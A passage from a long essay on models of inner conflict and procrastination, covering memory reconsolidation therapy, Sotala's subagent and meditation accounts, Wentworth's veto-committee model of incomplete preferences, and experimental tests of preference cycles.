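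Trials with trauma patients have a similar problem. *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing* (Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 randomised trials, nine of which tested treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Reconsolidation treatments had a large effect, but most of the trials had a significant risk of bias. In a trial in Nepal, *Tackling the global problem of traumatic stress in low-income countries*, 46 patients either took propranolol before recalling their trauma once a week for six weeks, or took the antidepressant paroxetine every day for 26 weeks. Both groups improved greatly and about equally, but the trial can't show whether propranolol contributed anything because no group recalled the trauma on a placebo. *Mapping memory at scale*, a review from July 2026, calls the results of propranolol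 trials in PTSD mixed.

### Does coherence therapy work, and why?

The claim that reconsolidation explains successful therapy has academic supporters. *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* (2015), by Lane, Ryan and colleagues, connects therapeutic change with new emotional experiences that update old memories. Leslie Greenberg, who ran the two-chair experiments, co-wrote the paper. If the claim is right, many therapies could work by the same process, including some whose founders had never heard of it.

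Inhibition can explain most of the same successes. Richard may have learned at that meeting that his colleagues don't mind confidence, and this new memory may inhibit the old one. He would feel just as free and pass the same check at the end of the session. The difference should show later, perhaps when he starts a job under a man who resembles his father. The distinction between inhibiting a memory and changing it may not be sharp. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that an extinguished fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction seems to weaken some of the brain connections that support it. Ordinary extinction may therefore add a new memory and also change the old one.

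Very few controlled trials have tested coherence therapy itself, but two of them concerned procrastination. Rice, Neimeyer and Taylor randomly assigned 37 adults with procrastination and perfectionism to coherence therapy or a self-help reading programme. The therapy reduced harmful perfectionism more than the reading programme, but it had no substantial effect on procrastination. Poor training is unlikely to explain that result, because Ecker helped to train the counsellors.

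With 18 people in one group and 19 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Its result is still some evidence against the view that people put off work mainly because they fear doing it badly. If that were the usual reason, a treatment that reduced perfectionism should also have reduced procrastination.

The other trial, the University of Barcelona's *Efficacy of Coherence Therapy for Procrastination*, compared the method with cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that had already worked for procrastination. It enrolled 31 students for three weekly sessions and a later booster, and the registry lists it as terminated. Most of the other evidence comes from cases like Richard's. The Coherence Psychology Institute's *The Hidden Depths of Procrastination* contains recordings of four real sessions, including one with a woman who kept avoiding a household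 repair. The clients were volunteers at training workshops for the therapy, so they probably expected it to work.

A larger trial might show that coherence therapy works but not why. To test whether reconsolidation explains the effect, researchers could borrow Schiller's design. Every client would first identify the old belief and an experience that contradicts it. In a later session, half would vividly recall the belief ten minutes before going over the contradiction, and the others at least six hours before. If reconsolidation is responsible, the first group should relapse less often, even though both groups would have done the same exercises.

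### How a protector might lose its reason

In Sotala's account of akrasia, a person can only overpower a protector, for example with a fine, unless something makes it stop objecting. Reconsolidation would do that. Eric gives in to every request because his protector, which puts a 20% probability on disaster, outbids his planner by 2 to 0.9. Suppose he feels the old danger while remembering a friend who took a refusal cheerfully, and the protector's estimate falls to 5%. It now bids only 0.5, less than the planner's 0.9, so Eric can refuse without a struggle.

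If the new learning only inhibits the old, the protector would still bid 2, but a separate memory of safety would offset part of that bid. The memory might offset 1.5 among friends, where Eric formed it, but only 0.5 at work. He would then refuse his friends but keep giving in to his manager. The subagent model can accommodate either result, so only the promise of a permanent and effortless change depends on reconsolidation.

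Reconsolidation doesn't depend on subagents, either. Eby, who denies that protectors are agents, uses it with his clients. He describes a man, Joe, who can't promote his work because his mother punished him for bragging. Joe loses the belief that bragging leads to disaster and starts promoting himself, but he feels vaguely bad about it and soon stops. A therapist who believes in parts might say that another protector had objected. Eby thinks Joe also learned from his mother that people who aren't punished for bragging grow up to be obnoxious, so Joe punishes himself. Either way, Joe has to find and change the second belief too. In Eby's experience, changing a belief takes 10 to 20 minutes with practice, but finding the right one takes much longer.

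## Meditation and the unified mind

Sotala thinks meditation can help people find hidden beliefs like Joe's, because it trains them to notice what their minds are doing. He draws on *The Mind Illuminated* (2015), a manual by John Yates, an American meditation teacher who trained as a neuroscientist and used the Buddhist name Culadasa.

### Culadasa's subminds

Culadasa divides the mind into subminds, some of which handle the senses while others produce thoughts and feelings. The podcast The One You Feed summarises his view that subminds compete for attention and that the conscious mind is a place they project into. This model is much like the global workspace, with subminds instead of processors.

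In the passages readers have collected in Goodreads' *The Mind Illuminated Quotes*, Culadasa explains why concentrating is hard. A person can choose to turn her attention to her breath, but not how long it stays there. An unconscious process weighs the breath against everything else she could attend to, and her attention moves when something else seems more important. She can influence this process only indirectly, by holding the same intention over many sessions until returning to the breath becomes a habit. Culadasa concludes that no "you" is in charge of the mind, and that meditation trains its parts to work towards common goals by consensus.

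He distinguishes a temporary consensus from a permanent one. During deep concentration, the subminds cooperate on a shared intention, but afterwards each returns to its own goals. The permanent kind supposedly comes from insight into things like impermanence and the absence of a self, after which the subminds share values such as compassion and no longer have fundamental conflicts. In a 2018 review of the book, Alexander explains that its ten stages mainly train concentration, on the assumption that this makes insight safer and easier to reach.

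On this account, a calm half-hour in the evening would not get Maud out of bed. The submind that wants sleep could cooperate while she watched her breath and still compete for control at six the next morning. Culadasa also advises people who put off meditating to sit down every day, without guilt or force, until it becomes a habit. That may well work, but procrastinators would have to start by doing the thing they are putting off.

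### Following one distraction

Sotala's *A mechanistic model of meditation* (2019) tries to explain how watching the breath could reduce inner conflict. Its main concept is introspective awareness, being conscious of what one's mind was doing a moment ago. Someone who starts thinking about dinner normally loses track of her previous thought, unless a subsystem has recorded it and brings a summary back into consciousness. Sotala compares this subsystem to a sense. He suggests that people can learn to notice more of their own thinking, just as they get better with practice at telling musical pitches apart.

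Suppose someone is attending to her breath when she smells cookies. She thinks how good a cookie would be, which leads her to think about dinner. Planning meals has been rewarding in the past, so it wins the competition for the workspace, and she forgets her breath. Five minutes later, she has chosen a meal and remembers that she was supposed to be meditating.

*The Mind Illuminated* tells her to congratulate herself for noticing and then return to the breath. In Sotala's model, her satisfaction rewards the subsystem that reminded her, which makes it a little more likely to interrupt again. With practice, she catches herself while she is still thinking about the cookie. She can then trace that thought back to the smell, and next time she may notice the smell before it leads to anything else. Sotala compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where a beginner first learns to correct large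 wobbles and then smaller ones.

Kavi, Friedman and Patow (2026), in *Thoughtseeds as Latent Causes*, simulate a similar cycle, with states for attending to the breath, wandering, noticing and redirecting attention. Sotala points out that practice can also go wrong, because a subsystem that checks only for the breath will keep finding it even if distracting thoughts come in between. Thinking that one is meditating well is pleasant, so a meditator may learn to think so whether or not it is true.

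Sotala connects this skill with inner conflict through the example of Richard, the therapy client who believed that people hate confidence. Richard's anxiety set off plans to escape. Noticing that he was anxious put different content into the workspace, which didn't set off those plans. As the anxiety and the noticing alternated, he became calm enough to put the belief behind the anxiety into words, and could later compare it with how his colleagues behaved. Someone with enough introspective awareness might do this during an ordinary day without a therapist.

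Maud's case could be similar. At six, the warmth of the bed may make her reach for the snooze button, while the thought "I'm reaching for the button because I'm warm" may not. Having that thought would then give her a chance to remember last night's plan. But if she needs more sleep than the plan allows, being aware of the conflict won't resolve it.

### The self as something the mind constructs

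In *A non-mystical explanation of “no-self” (three characteristics series)* (2020), Sotala takes up the Buddhist idea that no self controls the mind. He accepts that people exist but argues that the feeling of being a single observer who makes the decisions is one more piece of mental content that the brain produces.

He suggests looking at an object and trying to find the feeling of being the one who looks. When he does this with a plant, he finds a tension behind his eyes. He guesses that one subsystem supplies the sight of the plant, a second supplies the tension, and a third labels the tension as his location and combines everything into "I am seeing the plant". Taking that tension to be the observer is like mistaking the "YOU ARE HERE" mark on a map for the place it marks.

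The analogy doesn't show that the brain lacks a controller. The mark on a map is only ink, but the person reading the map is still standing somewhere. Likewise, the brain could produce a misleading feeling of a controller and still have a controller. To rule this out, Sotala relies on his multiagent model, in which no subsystem is permanently in charge. Meditation might make that model vivid, but evidence for the model has to come from elsewhere.

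If the model is right, it explains why sincere resolutions fail. Sotala imagines someone who says cruel things to his spouse in an argument, feels guilty the next morning and resolves never to do it again. The resolution comes from a different subsystem than the cruel words did, and that subsystem won't be in charge during the next argument. He expects the resolution to hold because he thinks of himself as a single agent. Maud may be making the same mistake at eleven at night. She would do better to put the alarm across the room, where it will affect her whichever subsystem is active in the morning.

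The sense of self is also hard to remove on purpose. Planning requires a starting point, so a person who wonders how to reach a state without a self has to represent herself as that starting point. Sotala compares this to asking Google Maps for directions to a state in which Google Maps is turned off.

One reader liked the post but complained that it lacked a clear definition of no-self, and suggested defining it as the observation that a self is made of parts and is not a basic thing. Sotala called the criticism fair. Under that definition, a person could accept no-self without ever meditating. A later LessWrong essay, *The Active Self*, describes the intuition that Sotala wants to explain. People credit their deliberate acts, but not their reflexes, to an inner decider, although the brain causes both.

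### Craving

Sotala uses the Buddhist term "craving" for motivation to have pleasant feelings and avoid unpleasant ones, as opposed to motivation to bring about some result in the world. For example, someone may want healthy teeth and judge that she should see a dentist, but also crave to avoid the unpleasantness of going. Since even thinking about the appointment is unpleasant, the craving can stop her from planning it.

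Sotala suggests that a craving works like a prediction that any acceptable plan has to satisfy. Suppose he has broken a promise to a friend. One craving supplies the prediction "I will stop feeling guilty", so he considers confessing. But the friend would be angry, and another craving supplies the prediction "nobody will be angry with me". He then considers saying nothing, but that brings back the guilt, so he may go back and forth indefinitely. With less craving, he would still find both prospects unpleasant, but he could compare their consequences and choose.

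He also thinks craving depends on the sense of self, because it involves the assumption that "I" must get rid of a feeling to be all right. His most striking evidence is a cold shower he took one evening when his sense of self had faded. He gasped and his heart raced, but he didn't mind, and he got out mainly because he wasn't sure how long it was safe to stay. By morning, his mind was mostly back to normal.

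One reader objected to Sotala's modelling of craving on binocular rivalry, because seeing two images alternate doesn't make anyone suffer. Sotala agreed that this counted against his explanation. Another reader proposed that craving is just unusually strong ordinary motivation, which Sotala accepted as possible. A third thought it simpler to say that an urge already includes the desire to act on it. Sotala answered that he and other meditators have felt an urge without any discomfort at resisting it.

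Even if he is right, losing a craving doesn't guarantee better choices. Sotala says it only gives a person the option of resisting an urge, if she has some reason to. Maud, for example, could stop minding the cold floor and still stay in bed.

### What the trials and tests found

Researchers have mostly tested whether meditation relieves anxiety and low mood, not whether it settles inner conflicts. Hoge and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 276 adults with anxiety disorders to an eight-week mindfulness course or the drug escitalopram. Average severity fell by 1.35 points on a seven-point scale with the course and 1.43 with the drug, so the course did about as well. In the MYRIAD trial (2022) of 8,376 pupils at 84 British schools, mindfulness lessons worked no better than the schools' usual teaching of social and emotional skills.

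An older review by Goyal and colleagues, *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (2014), combined 47 trials with 3,515 participants. Compared with control activities that took similar time and attention, mindfulness programmes reduced anxiety by 0.38 standard deviations after about eight weeks and by 0.22 after three to six months. The review found no evidence that meditation worked better than exercise, drugs or other therapies.

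These results suggest that meditation helps some anxious people, but they give little support to Sotala's explanation. A course could reduce anxiety through relaxation or regular practice at tolerating discomfort, without exposing any hidden belief. His defenders could reply that eight weeks is too short to develop much introspective awareness.

Tests of introspection bear on his model more directly, and their results are mixed. Baird and colleagues (2014) found in a randomised experiment that two weeks of meditation training made people better at judging whether their memories were accurate, but no better at judging their own perceptions. Fox and colleagues (2012) asked meditators how clearly they could feel different parts of their bodies. Experienced meditators' reports matched the known sensitivity of those parts better than novices' did, although the sensitivity figures came from earlier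 studies rather than from measurements of the meditators themselves.

Khalsa and colleagues (2008) asked people to detect their own heartbeats. Experienced meditators did no better than non-meditators, but they rated their performance higher and the task as easier. This is the trap Sotala describes, in which practice makes people more confident that they are observing well without making them observe any better.

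None of these experiments tested whether meditators can identify why they avoid a task. Researchers could test this by making people mildly averse to a task without knowing why, for instance by repeatedly pairing the task with an unpleasant smell. If Sotala is right, trained meditators should be more likely to work out the cause than people who spent the same time on another relaxing activity.

Looking closely at one's mind can also do harm. In a 2025 survey of nearly 900 American meditators, Van Dam and colleagues found that almost 60% reported at least one side effect from a checklist, about 30% had experienced something distressing, and 9% had had trouble functioning. Schlosser and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,232 regular meditators and found that 25.6% reported particularly unpleasant experiences. These were more common among people who had been on a retreat and those who practised only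 insight-style meditation. Surveys can't show that meditation caused the problems, since troubled people may be more likely to take it up.

Sotala warns that meditation can bring up traumatic memories before people are ready for them, and that they sometimes need professional help as a result. He has also heard advanced meditators say that they can no longer ignore their consciences enough to eat meat or tell white lies. In his introduction to the later series, *Insight meditation, enlightenment, what’s that all about?*, he says that he isn't telling anyone to meditate.

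### Calm is not agreement

A mind may be calm because its conflicts are resolved or because one side is suppressed. Sotala once had to do some work that he felt intensely anxious about. He let himself notice that he felt better whenever his attention was on the work, and after a while he was no longer conscious of the anxiety. He finished the work, but the process felt "internally violent", and he thought it would be too easy to repress any unpleasant thought that way.

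He therefore recommends caution from around the sixth of Culadasa's ten stages, where he noticed himself gaining this ability. A friend who had completed all ten also placed the risk at about that stage. A teacher of the method was less worried, and told Sotala that people who try to suppress their desires usually stop progressing or fall back to an earlier stage. Sotala later fell from about stage six to stage two or three, though he doesn't know why. Outside formal sessions, he now mostly observes his mind without interfering, or uses methods like IFS.

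To tell agreement from suppression, a meditator could check what happens when she stops concentrating. If Sotala's anxiety returned in full the next time he had to do similar work, he had only shut it out, but if it stayed away without effort, something had probably changed. This check could fail for someone who has learned to exclude unpleasant thoughts all day, and Sotala notes that expert meditators have sometimes ignored pain that should have sent them to a doctor.

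Meditators' reports are also weak evidence that the mind consists of subminds, because doctrine can shape what people find. From similar experiences, some Buddhist schools conclude that there is no self, while other schools, more often Hindu, conclude that everything is self. One retreat participant whom Sotala quotes was raking leaves when the rake, the trees and the sky all seemed to be "me". Someone who had just read Culadasa might describe the same moment as their subminds coming together.

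According to a review in The Philosopher, the philosopher Evan Thompson criticises the claim that science has proved Buddhists right about the self. Sotala, writing as ksotala on a book-review site, accepted a related doubt about whether meditation reveals objective truths about the brain, since it also actively reshapes the mind. This doesn't make the practice useless, because training could create cooperation where there was none before. But a meditator who observes subminds after months of practice can't be sure they were there when she started.

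Teachers' conduct is a problem for the idea that insight unifies the mind around good values. In August 2019, the board of Dharma Treasure, the Buddhist organisation Culadasa led, removed him over what it called sexual misconduct in the form of adultery. He later disputed the board's account. Sotala says Culadasa's actions helped make him more guarded about the method, as did an interview in which Culadasa discussed how practice first resolves many issues and then makes it possible to push down the rest.

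When a reader objected that enlightenment would work just as well for a murderer, Sotala agreed. He regards meditation as a skill, like physical exercise, that can help people understand and act on their values but won't give empathy to someone who has none. He thinks this is probably why many traditions consider moral training at least as important as meditation. This answer is enough to defend his own model, which predicts only that people will notice more of their conflicts, but not Culadasa's stronger claim that insight gives the subminds a shared commitment to compassion and harmlessness. Culadasa may never have reached that state himself, in which case he was not describing it from experience.

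## The mind as a committee with vetoes: Wentworth's model and its reversal

Culadasa drew on meditation for his picture of a mind that acts by consensus, and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar picture from decision theory. In *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 LessWrong post, he argued that a system can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit, and that such a system behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. By 2023 he had changed his mind, because the members could all do better by trading away some of their vetoes.

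### A committee ordering pizza

Writers on AI risk often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent either acts as if it maximises a utility function or throws away things it values. Cyclic preferences fit this claim, since a trader can take the coffee drinker's money and leave her with the cup she started with. Wentworth pointed out that an agent can also lack a utility function because some of its preferences are missing, and he thought such an agent need not lose anything it values.

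His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. We can draw these preferences as a graph, with arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. No path along the arrows connects pepperoni and mushroom or returns to its starting point. The agent trades only along the arrows, so no series of trades can bring it back to a pizza it has already traded away.

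Refusing to swap is different from being indifferent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the album's owner were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and hard to accept even as an ideal (cited in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026).

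One could still number the pizzas so that every arrow leads to a higher number, for example cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But numbering mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2 would work just as well, and either version suggests a hidden preference between the two that the agent doesn't have.

Wentworth therefore replaces the single number with a committee. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so their utilities are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. The committee makes a trade only if somebody gains and nobody loses. It will swap cheese for pepperoni, because the mushroom member loses nothing, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

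The same construction works for any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. Each member supplies a scale, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every member would agree to swap the second for the first. The smallest number of scales needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is 2 for the pizzas and 1 for any complete ranking. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

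### Hidden state

Wentworth cared about missing preferences because they arise whenever choices depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Her preferences look inconsistent if New York counts as one option, but become consistent if we split it into "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia". She can never swap one of these for the other, so she has no preference between them.

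In this example, the traveller's route is a hidden state, a fact that affects the system's choices but that an outsider can't see. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is how wealth is divided among the traders. Two markets with the same prices might respond differently to a large offer because cautious traders hold most of the wealth in one and bold traders hold most in the other. The traders won't give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between the two distributions. The market can be very hard to exploit even though no single utility function describes what it will buy.

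People's choices also depend heavily on their history. Wentworth suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, and that this gave a theoretical basis to models of the mind like Sotala's. He expected that if an AI could read a person's values from a complete brain scan, it would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one.

### Trading away the vetoes

The alignment researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that this argument had a gap. The committee never accepts a loss, but it can miss a gain that all its members want. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) illustrate this in *Why Not Subagents?* with a pizza they share. David Lorell's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John Wentworth's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

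Suppose they start with either mushroom or anchovy, at even odds. They then get one offer to replace whatever they have, with either anchovy or pepperoni, again at even odds. The result depends on which of them waives his veto:

| John's veto | David's veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
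| Waived | Waived | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| Waived | Kept | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Kept | Waived | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2 | 2.25 |

Both do better if they both waive their vetoes than if they both keep them. The chance of anchovy stays at 50%, while the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. Both would gain even with different utilities, as long as both still preferred pepperoni to mushroom. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so a single utility function can describe what they do.

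The bargain depends on the odds. If the offer were pepperoni 75% of the time, David would have to give up anchovy much more often than John would have to accept it. Waiving both vetoes would raise John's average from 1.875 to 2.5 but lower David's from 2.375 to 2.25, so David would refuse. They can solve this by randomising. John waives his veto for certain, and before any offer arrives they draw lots to give David a one in three chance of having to waive his too. The chance of anchovy is then 50% again, and the averages are 2.5 for David and 2 for John, so both gain.

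Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a contract like this is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another but can't rank a third (here, anchovy) against either. If no such trio exists, the system already has a utility function. By that test, the 2019 pizza agent already had one. Its preferences fit a utility of 0 for cheese, 1 each for pepperoni and mushroom, and 2 for both toppings, assuming a tiny penalty for trading keeps it from swapping options of equal utility. The original example was too simple to show what is special about incomplete preferences.

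### What the contract needs

First, David and John need a way to enforce the contract. As the table shows, David does better by keeping his veto whether or not John waives his, and the same is true for John. Their choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. David is most tempted to break the deal when they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni.

No court enforces agreements between parts of a mind. Suppose at eleven at night the part of Maud that wants sleep agrees to let her get up at six, in return for a lie-in on Sunday. At six, that part may not keep its promise. Beeminder's pledges could help enforce the bargain by adding a fine, and Ainslie's personal rules could help by making one broken promise threaten the rest.

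The members also need similar beliefs about which offers are coming. If David expects pepperoni 90% of the time and John expects even odds, no pair of probabilities for waiving their vetoes will look good to both. Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also make bets or buy insurance, which might still make a deal possible.

The third requirement is foresight, which the model handles awkwardly. David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. If nearby vegetarians were eager to give up sausage pizza for mushroom, a committee that planned ahead would accept a mushroom pizza it disliked and trade it for sausage. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the planning could come from outside, from a designer or evolution, or that the members could judge each pizza by what they expect to get for it later. In the second case, the contract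 would have to allow for those values changing with time and new information.

### Keeping the gaps

Thornley had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the famous coherence theorems don't exist. The best known of the results cited as coherence theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. The theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, which are those that do worse than some other policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete preferences.

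Agents with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose the woman in Thornley's example has the egg and a dollar. She might swap both for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and later swap the album for the egg alone. She has then lost a dollar without ever acting against a preference. But nothing compelled her to make both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by following Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. She can follow this policy without deciding whether she likes the egg or the album more.

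That policy prevents losses, but the pizza committee's problem is a missed gain. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed that an agent should look ahead and reject any plan if another available plan is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It can then choose arbitrarily among the rest. Of the four plans in the table, this rule eliminates only the one in which both vetoes stay. The agent has no preference among the other three, because in any pair, the plan that is better for David is worse for John. The agent therefore avoids the bad plan without completing its preferences.

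Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. This is true, but an agent can apply the rule to the probabilities of different trades instead, as in the table, where nobody knows which offer will come.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result about a rule adapted from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following this rule considers the plans that are acceptable now, then excludes any that were worse than one of the others at an earlier stage. If its preferences contain no cycles and it plans ahead, it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies having a utility function is therefore too strong. It holds for agents that use vetoes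 and don't look ahead, but not for every agent with incomplete preferences.

In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth replied that such an agent might only be completing its preferences earlier. Once it has picked a plan, it acts as if it preferred that plan's outcome. Petersen's post had compared this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay. In the discussion, Petersen added that an agent might choose differently if it got the same options again. The album's owner might take the album today and the egg with a dollar next week.

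Petersen is right about what the agent prefers, but someone who has to live with the agent may care more about what it does, as Wentworth argues. The agent's earlier choices can also narrow its later ones if it meets options it had never thought of, though Petersen proves that this effect has a limit.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent with gaps should want the pizza contract. The contract changes the result in two cases, from mushroom to anchovy in one and from anchovy to pepperoni in the other. The committee as a whole prefers neither change. Yet the contract improves the overall odds, because pepperoni takes the place of mushroom.

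Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a similar case, in which someone can't rank a career in law against one in poetry. One gamble makes her a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other swaps the careers and pays a dollar more either way. However the coin lands, she won't prefer the career she gets from the second gamble to the one she would have got from the first. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should still choose the second, because it offers the same careers at the same odds and an extra dollar. If they are right, an agent with incomplete preferences has a good reason to accept Wentworth and Lorell's bargain. But this is a reason to prefer one gamble to another, and the agent can accept it without deciding whether law is better than poetry.

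### Does the theorem show that people have subagents?

Wentworth's theorem shows that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. This doesn't mean everyone with such preferences has a committee inside. Someone may be unable to rank two careers, for example, because she knows little about them or hasn't thought the question through.

The choices don't even determine who would be on the committee. In the 2019 example, we could replace the two single-minded members with two who like both toppings, one ranking pepperoni above mushroom and the other mushroom above pepperoni. The new committee would make the same trades. A psychologist would want to know which pair was in the person's head but couldn't tell from the person's choices.

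The number of committee members also depends on the mathematics one uses. In a discussion with Petersen, Wentworth represented a set of preferences with two subagents. Petersen pointed out that another standard representation would need five for a simple version with three outcomes, one for each consistent way of completing the ranking. Wentworth thought he didn't need that many. In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, the set of utility functions is generally uncountable, which is not a plausible count of the parts of a mind. Petersen also noted that the results about avoiding dominated plans don't rely on subagents.

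Wentworth recognised that a mind could behave like a committee without being built as one. In reply to a commenter, he conjectured that evolution would favour real subagents because any arrangement of them avoids cyclic preferences, whereas most other designs would waste resources. But Sotala's example of majority voting shows that three subagents, each with consistent preferences, can produce a cycle. Wentworth's conjecture holds only if the subagents have vetoes, so evolution would have had to produce the veto rule as well as the subagents.

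Training can also produce preferential gaps without anyone designing a committee. Thornley (2025) wants AI systems to have no preference about when people shut them down, and argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that they could keep this gap by making a plan and sticking to it. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a single reward function that gave smaller rewards for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time. Their language model learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, while picking the best result available for each length. The model might contain competing parts, but its choices give no evidence of them.

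Thornley and Wentworth also mean different things by a missing preference. For Thornley, an agent without a preference chooses at random, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious status quo. A committee ordering its first pizza has nothing to keep, so the veto rule doesn't determine what it orders.

As a model of akrasia, the committee explains being stuck better than it explains giving in. If one part of Maud wants to sleep and another wants to get up, neither can change anything alone, so she stays in bed. But when Sotala stops working to look at his phone, the part that wanted to work should have vetoed the change. Sotala's own model handles this more easily, because the strongest bid wins even if other subagents oppose it. Akrasia also requires acting against your own judgment about which option is better, and the committee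 as a whole has no such judgment. Wentworth could let one member do the judging, but decision theory gives no reason to pick that member.

The 2023 argument makes the model harder to apply to people. If a mind's members were far-sighted and could enforce their bargains, they should have traded away their harmful vetoes long ago. Lena's decision to stop work at eight each evening looks like such a bargain, since it protects her free time and still lets her work on her thesis. If her conflict returns, the two sides may have been unable to enforce the deal, or they may have disagreed about what its results would be. The conflict could also come from a habit or fear that can't bargain, in which case the committee model would not apply.

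## What the models predict about human choices

Economists and psychologists have recorded many ordinary choices involving gambles, snacks, mugs and chores. Each model of inner conflict predicts patterns in those choices.

A veto committee should keep what it has when the alternative is better in some ways and worse in others, because any member can block the swap. In Sotala's model, a cue or a bad mood can change the subagents' bids, and therefore the choice, even if the options stay the same. Alexander's model predicts that the same amount of added support for an option has the same effect whether it comes from reward or from judgment. Ainslie's successive selves should abandon a plan to wait for a larger, later reward as the smaller one gets close. A single agent with noise has one ranking of its options but sometimes chooses a lower-ranked one at random.

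| Model | Predicted pattern | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto committee | Keeps what it has; no cycles | Swaps freely between unlike things, or trades in a circle |
| Competing bids | Choices shift with cues, stress and mood | Choices stay the same whatever the cue or mood |
| Weighed evidence | Only the total support matters | Two reasons together do no more than the stronger one alone |
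| Successive selves | Plans reverse as the smaller reward gets close | Plans change just as often in favour of the later reward |
| Single agent with noise | Random errors, mostly between options of similar value | Errors consistently lean one way |

### Do people choose in cycles?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. He used five gambles which, in 2007 prices, ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ so little in probability that a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is hard to ignore, so the same person may choose the likelier prize. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and showed them each pair 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person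 chose it more than half the time, and he reported cycles like the one from A to B to C and back to A.

That way of counting can produce a cycle from orderly preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student's advisor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer of two places. Her ranking of the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop is consistent within each day but changes from day to day. As a result, two times in three she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center.

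If a person always chooses by some consistent ranking, however often it changes, her choices must satisfy

*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1.

The advisor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Someone with figures of 90%, 90% and 70% would score 1.1, which no mixture of rankings could explain. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants broke the rule by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the rule significantly, and both came from the same student. The test had a reasonable chance of detecting violations, since it rejected 77% of simulated data sets drawn from outside the permitted range.

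These results remove most of the evidence for cycles, but they don't favour a single agent over several. The advisor's three buildings could equally be three moods, three subagents that take turns, or even three people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes snack choices in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. For one person with a fixed ranking and ordinary noise, the last figure should be at least 84%. A crowd in which each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it can produce all three figures.

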